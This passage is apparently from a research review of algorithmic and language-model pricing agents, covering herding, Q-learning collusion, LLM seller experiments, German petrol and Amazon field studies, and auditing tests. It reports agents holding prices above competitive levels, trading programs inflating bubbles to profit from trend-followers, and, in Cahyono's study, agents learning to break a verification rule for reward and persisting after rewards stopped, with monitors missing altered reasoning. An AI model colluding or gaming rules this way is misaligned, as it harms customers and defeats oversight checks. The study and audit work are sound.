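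Optimism has also helped agents that learn separately, though the benefit varies by task. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made agents ignore signs that an action was worse than usual. Their method beat strong baselines on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the other six. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a small grid world with a heavily penalised route to the best position. Optimistic learners spent most of their time at that position, while ordinary learners spent most of their time at a safer, poorer one. When two agents had to balance a ball on a table, however, the optimistic method scored 169.2, hysteretic learning 167.9 and ordinary Q-learning 167.1. The difference between the first two was smaller than the variation between runs, so the ball task is weak evidence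 that the optimistic method improves on hysteretic learning.

### Herding on shared results

Agents can also fail together when they don't affect each other's payoffs and share only their results. Suppose customers arrive one after another, read all earlier reviews and choose between two products. The customers are greedy, meaning that each picks the product with the better average rating so far and none experiments for the benefit of later customers.

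Suppose the better of two products satisfies 60 per cent of buyers, the worse one satisfies 40 per cent, and each starts with one review. There is a 16 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the better product's review is bad and the worse one's is good. The better product then has an average of 0, while the worse one's average can fall but never reach 0, because its first review was good. Every later customer therefore buys the worse product, and the better one never gets a new review that could correct the mistake.

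More starting reviews make such extreme luck rare. With ten for each product, the chance that all ten for the better one are bad is about 1 in 10,000. But Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that much milder bad luck is enough. If the products are close in quality, the probability that nobody ever chooses the better one is at least a constant times

1 ÷ √N

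where N is the number of starting reviews for each product. A hundred times as many reviews therefore reduce this minimum only to a tenth.

The group gets stuck only if the better product starts with an unluckily low average and the worse product's average then never drops below it. "Close in quality" means a difference of no more than about 1 ÷ √N, so each customer loses little in these cases, though the total loss keeps growing with the number of customers. For a larger, fixed difference, the guaranteed probability of getting stuck falls exponentially as the number of starting reviews grows. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it gives the rate at which the risk shrinks but not its size.

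In a related result, customers have no reviews but know the distribution from which each product's success rate is drawn, with an average of 0.6 for one product and 0.5 for the other. There is then at least a 10 per cent chance (0.6 − 0.5) that nobody ever tries the second product, which may be the better one.

Pessimistic customers get stuck too, however pessimistic they are. Optimists, who judge products with few reviews favorably, make failure less likely. Even a small share of them helps everyone, because the others can read their reviews. In the climbing game, by contrast, a lone optimist earns −30 and gives its partner more reason to be cautious.

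Customers who buy more than once have a reason to experiment for themselves. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, asked whether this is enough to keep a group from settling on a poor option. In their model, each agent makes a fixed number of choices in a row, each try slightly reduces the agent's payoff, and the agent explores as much as suits its own interests. The group still settles on a poor option with positive probability, for any fixed number of choices per agent. Once a better option's shared record looks bad enough, a single agent has too few choices left to justify trying it again.

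Whether greedy learners can recover without experiments depends on how much they can learn about one option from another. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) found the exact condition for problems with a finite set of possible payoffs. Greedy learning succeeds if knowing the true payoff of any inferior option would show that it is inferior. For example, if customers know that two products' success rates add up to 1, a product that satisfies 40 per cent of its buyers must be the worse one. Without such knowledge, there is a "decoy", a possible state of the world in which the inferior option has the same payoff as in reality but is the best available. Greedy learners cannot rule out the decoy from what they observe while choosing that option. Slivkins and colleagues conclude that greedy learning is usually at risk of failure when all choices are made in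 the same circumstances, although the probability of failure may be very small. It does better when circumstances vary widely and results in one case apply to others.

### When lenders share a record

Herding can harm people other than those making the choices. Lenders, for instance, must grant a loan to learn whether the borrower repays. A simple calculation shows how a record shared among lenders could shut out a whole group of applicants.

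Suppose a repaid loan earns a lender 1 and a default costs it 4, so lending breaks even when 80 per cent of borrowers repay. In one group of applicants, 90 per cent would repay. Five lenders each make ten loans to this group, and a lender continues only if it has observed a repayment rate of at least 80 per cent.

| | Chance that a particular lender stops | Chance that all five stop |
|---|---|---|
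| Each lender uses its own ten loans | 7% | About 2 in a million |
| All use the pooled record of fifty | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Pooling records makes every lender more accurate, but it also leads them to make the same mistakes. When lenders keep separate records, an applicant rejected by one can almost always borrow from another. With shared records, unlucky early results lead every lender to reject the applicants at once, even though nine in ten would have repaid. An employer that stops hiring from a particular college likewise never finds out how the rejected graduates would have performed.

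These figures are invented, and the theorems on herding do not show how often real lenders make this mistake. Lenders may also avoid it if they can predict one group's repayments from those of similar borrowers elsewhere, the kind of link between options that Slivkins and colleagues require. Without that link, a lender has to make new loans to the group to find the mistake. The shared record suggests that every such loan would lose money, and the lender that made it would bear the risk alone while the other four learned from the result without risking any money.

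## Do language-model agents make the same errors?

The lenders in the last example shared a record of past loans. Agents that run on the same language model share much more, even before their first decision. A language model learns from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues, and an agent is a language model working on a task, such as setting a shop's prices. If the model learned something false about prices in training, every seller that uses it starts with the same error.

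Language-model agents also learn differently once they are at work. A Q-learner starts with an arbitrary table and changes one entry at a time. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works. Whatever it learns is in the text it receives before each decision (its prompt), which may include a record of past periods and notes the agent wrote for itself. If someone deletes that text, the agent loses what it learned. It has no learning rate and no separate estimate for each price. It can also reason in words about what a rival might do, which a Q-learner cannot.

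In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) directly compared Q-learners with language-model agents as investors deciding whether to withdraw early from a simulated mutual fund. When the fund's assets might default, the Q-learners withdrew too often. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) explains that they tended to move together and often coordinated on the wrong action because their learning had reinforced it. The language-model investors stayed closer to what economic theory recommends, but they were harder to predict as a group because their beliefs differed. Language models avoided the Q-learners' shared error in this game, but they have done less well at setting prices.

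### Four sellers and four models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners. As Lee (2026) describes the design in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, each agent received an instruction to maximise long-run profit, the recent price history, and its own short plans and insights. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few dozen periods, far sooner than the Q-learners had settled. Harmless-looking changes to the prompt affected how high prices went, and the agents expressed concern about price wars in their plans.

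That concern suggests a strategy, but an agent can worry about a price war that its rivals would never start. Lee's own experiment gives a better idea of what rivals do. It had four sellers with a unit cost of 1, a competitive price of 1.33 and a cartel price of 2.05. The sellers used the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Each agent saw the last 20 periods and its own latest plan and insight, of up to 40 words each. It did not know how demand depended on price. Lee ran each kind of market 20 times for 200 periods and measured the last 50:

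| Sellers | Average Δ | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers charged more than a cartel would have but earned less than competing sellers would, so a profit index alone would have missed the harm to customers. Their prices drifted for all 200 periods and mostly ended between 2.8 and 3.2. Their written plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay close to rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last, which is neither a cartel strategy nor competition.

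### Whether the agents explore enough

A seller that doesn't know the demand for its product has to explore by trying different prices. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested language models of the time on the tasks that bandit algorithms were designed for. Most of the models failed to explore reliably without help, such as a ready-made summary of past results.

Lee's price records suggest that small models from 2025 and 2026 have a similar weakness. Each model chose its words with some randomness, at a "temperature" of 1, yet every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, in 220 cases each. Random word choice therefore adds little exploration when a model is nearly certain which number to write. Prices moved a lot in the first 30 periods. After that, Gemini sellers changed their price in only 8 per cent of periods and Claude sellers in 3 per cent, and many sellers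 never changed theirs again.

The memory then makes the problem worse. Once prices have stayed the same for 20 periods, every row in an agent's history is identical, and only the 40-word insight can preserve what the agent learned earlier about other prices.

In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices froze at 3.00, the sellers' opening price. Under Lee's demand formula, each seller earned about 0.034 per period. A seller that alone cut its price would have earned about 0.048 at 2.90 and about 0.54 at 1.79, sixteen times what it earned at 3.00. Fear of retaliation could not justify staying at 3.00, because even a permanent return to competition would have paid more, at 0.08. The agents nevertheless described the 3.00 price as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no seller had an incentive to leave.

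These four markets show a clear learning error. Nearly all Gemini sellers changed their price at some point in the first 30 periods, so they either tried too few other prices or drew the wrong lesson from them. The error also began differently than in Q-learning, where a stuck learner has an outdated estimate from its own experience. The Gemini sellers all chose 3.00 before they had any experience of the market.

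### High prices that nobody defends

The more profitable markets, where prices settled near the cartel level, are harder to classify. If three sellers charge the cartel price of 2.05, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50, but a credible threat of retaliation would give it a good reason to keep its price at 2.05.

Lee measured how often sellers cut their own price in the period after a rival newly undercut them by at least one cent. In the first 30 periods, the Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek sellers did so between 51 and 63 per cent of the time. After that, the Gemini sellers did so 22 per cent of the time and the Claude sellers 18 per cent. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged six cents less on average, and the Gemini sellers let the gap persist. Δ was 0.87 for the DeepSeek sellers and 0.59 for the Gemini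 sellers.

This resembles a deviation test in which the rival does not respond, which is the usual sign of spurious collusion. It is weaker evidence than a forced deviation would give, because the agents chose their own price cuts and many were small. A cut to 1.50 might have provoked a stronger reaction.

The agents may also have avoided undercutting because they expected such a reaction. The DeepSeek sellers mentioned a price war in 53 per cent of periods and the Gemini sellers in 26 per cent. This expectation had some basis early on, when sellers often answered price cuts. Later it would have been mostly wrong, at least for small cuts, but a seller that never undercuts cannot discover this. The result would be an experience-based equilibrium in which the untested belief is about how rivals behave. The agent reasons strategically from a premise that may be false, and training could have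 given all the sellers the same premise.

### When instructions and results come apart

Another way to separate strategy from error is to change an agent's goal and see whether its prices change accordingly. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper for a machine-learning conference, did this with a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The same model set prices for two sellers over 300 periods. The competitive price was 1.47 and the cartel price was 1.93. The researchers started the agents near the competitive price, so a high opening price could not explain the outcome.

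| Instruction | Average price | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit and collude | 1.78 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| Maximise demand | 1.84 | 0.03 |
| Maximise profit, with the market described as an abstract maths problem | 2.83 | −1.31 |

An explicit instruction to collude raised both prices and profits, so the agents had some ability to act on a shared goal. Most of the other results point to poor optimisation. Demand falls as the price rises, so an agent told to maximise demand should charge as little as possible, but these agents charged no less than those told to maximise profit. The instruction to avoid collusion lowered profits by raising prices, which hurt both sellers and customers. Such instructions worked better on a more recent model, GPT-5.4.

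The researchers also added noise and found that, if anything, it made collusion worse. Among Q-learners, noise weakens price-trigger threats and makes lockstep less likely, but it strengthens over-pruning. The result therefore fits a learning error or a habit from training better than a finely tuned threat, but this is only a hint, because language models may react to noise differently from Q-learners. The agents' written reasoning didn't settle the question either. When the researchers altered the model internally to make it compete or collude, seven language models that read the reasoning failed to detect the change.

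### Behaviour that outlives its reward

The pricing experiments do not show how long a joint habit lasts once the reason for it has gone. Cahyono (2026) tested this in *Sticky Collusion*, using a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang designed about checking work. Two agents each examine a piece of code for bugs, then exchange messages of at most 200 characters and decide whether to accept each other's work. A rule forbids accepting work without the complete log of how the other agent did it, but the log is far too long to fit in a message. An agent that follows the rule must therefore always reject.

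The reward favours breaking the rule. An agent earns 10 points if it judges its partner's work correctly and another 10 if the partner judges the agent's work correctly. Since most work is correct, accepting usually earns points. Fresh agents began by rejecting, then learned from the rewards to accept. Cahyono calls it collusion when both agents accept in the same round.

The experiment used GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For each model, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs right after their second joint acceptance, then continued every history under different conditions. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted:

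| Change after the second joint acceptance | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop and the agents receive a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unverified acceptance costs 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
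| Rewards stop and the past chat disappears | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Rewards stop and all memory disappears | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received rewards didn't accept together at all. The reward therefore started the behaviour, and the text in the agents' memory kept it going.

Continued acceptance after a notice that rewards have ended is better evidence of a habit than continued acceptance under the penalty. The penalty cancels the 10 points an agent earns for correctly accepting a partner's work, but the agent still earns 10 when the partner accepts its work. Two agents that accept each other's correct work therefore earn 10 each, while two that reject it earn nothing, so agents that keep accepting under the penalty could be cooperating sensibly. They no longer have that reason to accept after the notice.

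Several further tests suggest that the agents had learned a general belief and were not honouring an arrangement with their partner:

- When Cahyono stopped the rewards and replaced one agent with a fresh one, the remaining agent still accepted 73 per cent (GPT-6-Luna), 99 per cent (DeepSeek) and 56 per cent (Gemini) of the newcomer's work. The newcomer never accepted anything.
- An auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the full log had arrived, with a penalty for the partner if they said no. They told the truth all 60 times.
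- After a change that let complete logs through, colluding agents accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

Cahyono describes the belief as the view that a summary is enough evidence. Like an outdated Q-value, it reflects rewards that the agent no longer receives. A small trial with five GPT-6-Luna histories supports the comparison. Agents that remembered only their last five rounds accepted less and less as the rewarded rounds dropped out of memory, and joint acceptance had ended by the sixth round after the rewards stopped. Among agents with the full history, it continued at 72 per cent.

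Simple repetition does not explain the results. When Cahyono also took histories from before the first joint acceptance, in which the agents had mostly rejected, and changed the rule to allow summaries, nearly all agents accepted at once. The persistence depends on the task. When GPT-6-Luna agents had to check answers from a database instead of code, the notice that rewards had stopped cut joint acceptance to 1 round in 25. The experiment also includes only pairs that began colluding within ten rounds, so it may overstate how persistent the habit is in general.

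Replacing an agent helps only briefly if the rewards continue. Even when the new agent ran on a different model, joint acceptance returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 cases. In a small pricing trial with GPT-6-Luna, a new seller broke up the high-price pattern, but it did so by charging even more than a cartel would. Replacement doesn't help if the new agent's training makes it start with too high a price.

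### Agreement for no reason

The agents in Cahyono's game received rewards for what they did. Giordano De Marzo and colleagues used no rewards in their experiment, which was published in *Science Advances* and described by Öz (2026) in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, the agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory, and the prompt contained no instruction to agree or to follow the majority. Most of the ten models still tended to pick the more popular option, and a small lead could grow until the whole group agreed.

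De Marzo and colleagues found that the models differ in a single number, the "majority force", which measures how strongly the majority attracts an agent. The same mathematics describes how atoms in a magnet line up. In a standard version of the magnet model, an agent chooses option A with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2β*m*))

where *m* is A's lead as a share of the group and β is the strength of the attraction. If 60 of 100 agents hold A, *m* is 0.2. With β = 2, the next agent chooses A with a probability of 69 per cent, so the lead tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the probability is 55 per cent and the lead tends to shrink. The dividing line is β = 1.

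Agreement became very unlikely above a certain group size, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest group in the experiment. More capable models generally agreed in larger groups, though all these models are several generations old.

Agreeing on a meaningless option harms nobody, but De Marzo warns that groups of individually well-behaved agents can get stuck in a harmful state through conformity alone. The experiment did not test this, since neither option was better and agents had no evidence of their own that might have made them resist. Lee's GPT sellers are a closer example of harmful conformity, because they stayed near their rivals' prices even when those prices were so high that everyone earned less than they would have under competition.

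### Biases that come with the model

Unlike conformity, a shared bias doesn't require agents to see one another's choices, as the identical opening prices of the Gemini sellers showed. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found such biases among language-model traders in a simulated auction. The traders had a strong tendency to sell assets that had gained value and keep those that had lost it, which is called the disposition effect. They also expected recent price movements to continue. If only one trader wrongly expects a price to keep rising, others can profit by trading against it, but when many expect the rise, their purchases push the price up and seem to confirm the expectation. The simulated markets reproduced price patterns known from experiments with people, including bubbles.

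The researchers could strengthen or weaken particular biases by changing the prompts, which changed the size of the bubbles. This is good evidence that the biases contributed to the bubbles. It also means that an operator who gives every trader the same prompt can create the same error in all of them without retraining.

The evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies protects against shared errors. According to Cahyono, a 2026 study by Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues found that models from the same family more often make the same choice when they cannot communicate. Yet Lee found no significant overall difference between markets with one model (average Δ of 0.40) and markets with several (0.31). Prices depended on which models were combined. Gemini's high opening price pulled prices up even when half the sellers used DeepSeek, while the market with one seller of each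 kind ended near the competitive price in half of its runs. Mixing models helps if their errors differ enough to offset each other, which choosing models from different companies does not guarantee.

### Whether ability replaces error with strategy

*Machine Spirits* (2026) suggests that mistakes alone don't explain the high prices and bubbles, because better models may not avoid them. The paper simulated an asset market using Qwen3-14B, a language model whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the model. Without reasoning, the traders produced no speculative bubbles in 40 runs. With reasoning, they produced one in each of 20 runs, and prices strayed further from the asset's value.

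Reasoning changed the combined effect of the agents' biases. It did not make accurate traders inaccurate, because 90 per cent of the agents without it also had measurable biases. The result does not show that the reasoning traders were exploiting one another, because a bubble can form either when traders expect to sell to somebody more foolish or when they all misjudge where the price is going.

A follow-up study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji provides clearer evidence of strategy, although its traders are reinforcement learners and not language models. The reactive programs in their earlier market learned from an outcome only after it had happened. The new ones also plan, anticipating how today's trade will affect later opportunities. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes a market that also contained trend-followers, investors who buy because a price is rising. After good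 news, the planning programs learned to buy together and push the price above the asset's true value. The trend-followers joined in, and the programs then sold at a profit while the price fell back.

This is harder to coordinate than trading less. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, names two obstacles. Once a large bubble has formed, following the original plan is no longer in each speculator's interest. If a speculator deviates early enough to prevent a large bubble, the others can do little to punish it. The programs overcame both obstacles without communicating, by using a layered version of the price-trigger strategy. When trend-following was strong, they repeatedly learned to create and exploit bubbles.

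Goldstein calls the threats that reactive programs learn in quiet markets "artificial intelligence" and their over-pruning in noisy markets "artificial stupidity". The planning programs show that more ability can add a new and more damaging strategy, but Goldstein's account of them does not establish whether it also removes the stupidity. A program that can predict what a large order would earn has less reason to stop placing such orders after a few unlucky results. But its prediction depends on its model of the market, and a planner whose model leaves out its rivals could make the same mistake as the sellers who ignored each other's prices.

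## Does any of this happen in real markets?

All the high prices described so far arose in simulations. Sceptics argue that the conditions behind them rarely exist in real markets, and they mainly criticise the experiment by Calvano and colleagues. Some of their objections also apply to learning errors, but one suggests that these errors are more common than Calvano and colleagues believed.

### The case against Q-learning

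Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) first object, in *Artificial Collusion*, that Q-learning takes too long. At the original experiment's discount factor (δ = 0.95), everything a firm earns after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1 per cent to the total it is trying to maximise, but the programs needed at least 400,000 periods to settle. With δ = 0.9999, which suits a firm that changes its prices daily and faces an interest rate of 3.7 per cent, that cutoff rises to about 84,500 periods, which is still too short. Raising δ further doesn't solve the problem either. In a simplified version with two prices, the share of runs that ended in a working threat fell towards zero as δ approached 1.

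In the first 165 periods, the programs choose prices at random almost every time, so their profit depends on the range of prices the researchers gave them. Random pricing earns about a quarter more than competition would in the original range, but about a quarter less in a range centred on the competitive price.

The second objection is that the programs were too well matched. Both used the same algorithm, learning rate, exploration schedule, price range and initial estimates, and they started at the same moment. Calculating the initial estimates also required knowledge of demand that the firms were not supposed to have. The version of *Artificial Collusion* published in *Management Science* says that this much synchronisation suggests "the need for an explicit cartel agreement".

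Third, a firm could earn more with a different program. Den Boer and colleagues tested Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm that keeps a score for each price and chooses high-scoring prices more often. With δ = 0.9999 and all profits counted from the start, two Q-learners earned a Δ of 0.49 each. When Exp3 played against a Q-learner, Exp3 earned 0.62 and the Q-learner earned 0.26. Two Exp3 programs earned 0.37 each. Each firm therefore does better with Exp3 whatever its rival uses, although both would earn more if both used Q-learning. With δ = 0.95, the choice of program made almost no difference.

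### Which objections apply to learning errors

The objection about time applies mainly to threats, because a program cannot learn that its rival punishes price cuts while the rival still chooses most of its prices at random. In the two-price version, the forgiving threat called win-stay, lose-shift became an equilibrium only after the exploration rate fell below 29 per cent. Learning errors can arise before exploration falls that far. The optimistic programs of Asker and colleagues got stuck within several thousand periods, and sellers that fit a demand line can get stuck within a hundred. Over-pruning is the exception, because the trading simulations ran for at least 20 million periods.

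The objection about matching programs is serious for lockstep, which is most likely when sellers use the same algorithm and change their prices at the same time. It matters less for over-pruning, where bad luck affects each program separately, and for sellers that fit a demand line, whose prices only have to move in the same direction.

When better programs are available, high prices are harder to sustain through learning errors than through threats, because a firm can switch to a better program and undercut a stuck seller without facing retaliation.

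Den Boer and colleagues also question whether the original programs had learned to collude, an objection that applies only to genuine collusion. In their two-price version, about 43 per cent of 1,000 runs ended with both programs using a threat that was an equilibrium, but both programs charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time. Such threats explain less than three fifths of the high prices. Some of the other runs may contain imperfect threats, but the rest are what they call "collusion by mistake".

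A threat and an error can occur in the same pair. In an example from Den Boer and colleagues, put in terms of the payoff table, both sellers normally charge the high price. If the first seller undercuts the second, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one, which looks like punishment. But if the second undercuts the first, the first does not react. The second seller therefore earns 2 in every period when it could earn 3. A deviation test that forces only the first seller to cut its price would miss this error.

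### Faster ways to reach high prices

Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms could train their programs in a simulator before using them. Den Boer and colleagues reply that a firm can learn what its customers will pay only by selling to them. Their reply is good where demand is unknown, but it does not remove the risk of errors. If two firms train their programs in the same inaccurate simulator, both may learn the same wrong lesson.

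Firms could also use algorithms that learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a soft actor-critic method, in which one neural network estimates how profitable each price is and another chooses the price. The program applies results from one price to similar prices, so it learns more from each period than a Q-table does. In the market used by Calvano and colleagues, pairs of these programs reached an average Δ of about 0.3 within 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices change hourly.

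In 36 per cent of Frick's deviation tests, the forced price cut did not raise the seller's profit. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because it was 41 per cent after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive and a seller had little to gain from a cut. When a cut did raise profit, the gain was typically only hundredths of a per cent. But the gain is averaged over 100 periods, only one of which contained the forced cut, so it understates what a seller could earn by undercutting repeatedly if its rival never responded.

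A different method, proximal policy optimisation, was much faster. Frick reports that it passed a Δ of 0.8 in about 5,000 periods, or about seven months if prices change hourly. It charged high prices whatever the rival did, so the fastest and most profitable collusion in the study was spurious.

Simple estimation software needs even less time. In the simulated rental market of Baek and colleagues, much of the increase came within 50 periods of the end of exploration. Prices set by language-model agents, which start with what they learned in training, rose within a few dozen periods. The timescale objection is therefore strong against threats learned by Q-learning from scratch, but weak against these errors. But a period still has to be long enough for a firm to see how its price affects its sales, so 50 periods could mean two days for a petrol station and years for a landlord.

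### Whether firms would choose such settings

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues take the objection about matching programs further in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025). They let two designers each choose from ten possible values for their Q-learner's learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor. They simulated all one million combinations for 40,000 rounds each and counted the profits earned while the programs were still learning.

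Only one pair of settings left neither designer with a reason to change. Both programs had a learning rate of 0.12, a discount factor of 0.22 and an exploration rate of about 28 per cent. Their prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Letting exploration fade, as most of the earlier experiments did, was never a designer's best choice. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that steady high prices require designers to choose their settings jointly, and regard this as explicit collusion.

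The simulations support the claim that competing designers would avoid such settings if they had to pay for their programs' mistakes during learning. They do not show that firms with matching settings have made an agreement, because two firms may buy the same product and keep its defaults. Few managers would accept software that sets more than a quarter of its prices at random. Carissimo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which algorithms firms use.

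The result can be different if training costs nothing. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) trained 500 pairs of Q-learners, then matched programs that had not trained together. The programs played for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. Each owner could choose a type of program, such as one that cooperates but is easy to exploit, and how fast it would keep learning.

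When both sellers had the same costs, owners acting only in their own interest could both choose cooperative programs that were easy to exploit but learned quickly, resulting in a Δ of about 0.7. When one seller had lower costs, its owner preferred a competitive program, and the high prices largely disappeared. High prices therefore do not always require owners to coordinate their settings, but they seem to depend on the sellers being similar.

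Luo and colleagues found no credible threats between the trained programs, meaning no punishments that would be rational to carry out. Some programs still responded to rivals in a way that made cooperation the rival's most profitable choice, so the high prices were not necessarily all errors.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), compares German petrol stations' profit margins before and after they adopted pricing software. The software became widely available to them in 2017, and stations must report every price change to the authorities in real time.

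No public record shows which stations adopted pricing algorithms, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices, such as how often it changed them and how quickly it reacted to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this condition, most of them in the summer of 2017. Assad and colleagues' 2021 draft used three measures and put the share at about 30 per cent, so the count depends considerably on the method.

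Stations that buy software may also differ from those that do not, for example by having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted whether each station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had done so, because a brand's decision to support the software should have little to do with the circumstances of a single station.

Clark and Ershov (2023), summarising their team's study, report that adopting the software raised margins by about 15 per cent. The effect came from stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40 per cent. This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, because stations without competitors should have gained too if it had raised profits only by predicting demand better.

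Two further findings suggest a learned threat. According to Assad and colleagues' 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms. Stations also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with their own, but no more likely to follow a rival's price increase.

A simple Q-learner could hardly have learned such a threat in a year. With hourly price changes, a year has 8,760 periods, about a hundredth of the number that Calvano and colleagues' programs needed. But commercial software has a head start because it first trains on past data. Vendors also say their software accounts for competitors' prices, which makes it less likely that the stations were fitting demand lines that left out their rivals.

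### Sellers on Amazon

*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, by the economist Leon Musolff, compares prices before and after Amazon sellers started using a repricing tool, which changes their prices automatically. The sellers cut their own prices by 16.93 per cent, and market prices fell by 9.67 per cent.

Companies that sell these tools responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that its competitors will follow. Where a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent. Musolff's model suggests the average price over such a cycle will be the monopoly price. But the cycles were rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

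The American Antitrust Institute (2025) cites evidence that algorithms lower prices only briefly before raising them. Musolff's figures support a more modest claim. A market where prices fell by 9.67 per cent and then rose by 11.4 per cent would end less than 1 per cent above where it started, and most markets in the data had no such cycles. People designed the resetting strategies to raise prices, so those strategies have little to do with learning errors.

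More recent work suggests the effect depends on how customers shop. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) studied sellers whose algorithms choose both prices and advertising. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* reports that prices climb higher where shoppers compare more products, as they do with electronics. Amazon shoppers typically look at only 15 products.

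### Why price data do not reveal the cause

Price records show what happened, but to tell a threat from an error, a researcher needs to know what would have happened after a price cut that the seller never made. The main findings from Germany are compatible with both explanations:

| Finding | Explanation with a threat | Explanation with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Margins rise only if all stations adopt | Every station must be able to punish | A single station that undercuts would end the error |
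| Margins start to rise after about a year | The programs need time to learn to punish | The programs' estimates need time to go wrong together |
| Stations answer price cuts at once | The programs punish undercutting | The software has a fixed rule to match price cuts, or both stations react to the same news |

The immediate response to price cuts suggests a threat rather than a shared error, which would not be expected to cause such a response by itself. But to show that the threat kept margins high, the researchers would also need to show that the response made undercutting unprofitable. Assad and colleagues' 2021 draft mentions correlated mistakes, like those Hansen and colleagues simulated, as another possible explanation for high algorithmic prices.

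MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that standard features of pricing software can also keep prices above the competitive level without any collusion. Someone who sees only the prices cannot easily distinguish this from a learning error.

Nobody has traced high prices in a real market to a learning error, or firmly established a learned threat in one. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the petrol brands or their software suppliers. They mention American lawsuits over rents and Las Vegas hotel rooms, but these allege that competitors coordinated through shared software, which is a different claim. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because researchers in the German study could not observe which stations used the software or what it had learned.

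## How can an auditor tell an error from a strategy?

An auditor who can run the pricing programs can see two things that a price record leaves out, which are how much a seller would gain by deviating if nobody responded and how much it would then lose when the others did respond. If the loss cancels the gain, keeping the price high is a sound strategy, but otherwise a seller that never undercuts is making an error. Under competition, a seller has nothing to gain by deviating.

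Researchers have proposed several tests based on this principle:

| Test | Under a learning error | Under a learned threat | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force one agent to cut its price | The others do not react, and the cut pays | The others react, and the cut does not pay | Control of one agent, and working copies of the others |
| Remove the memory of past prices | Prices stay high | Prices fall | Retraining all agents in a simulated market |
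| Lower the agents' patience | Prices usually stay high | Prices fall | The same |
| Add noise | Over-pruning gets worse, lockstep gets weaker | The threat gets weaker | The same |
| Retrain one agent against the others | It learns to undercut and earns more | It finds nothing better, if the threat is complete | Frozen copies of the others, or detailed records |
| Measure regret | High | High | One seller's prices, sales and price probabilities, and a range for its costs |

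### Removing what a threat needs

A seller must remember past prices to punish other sellers for them. *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) therefore treats a strategy that depends on past play as necessary for collusion. If prices fall once the programs lose their memory, as profits did in the quiet trading market, a threat of punishment was probably keeping them high. If prices are high without memory, that shows an error can produce high prices in that market, but the same programs may still have relied on a threat when they had a memory.

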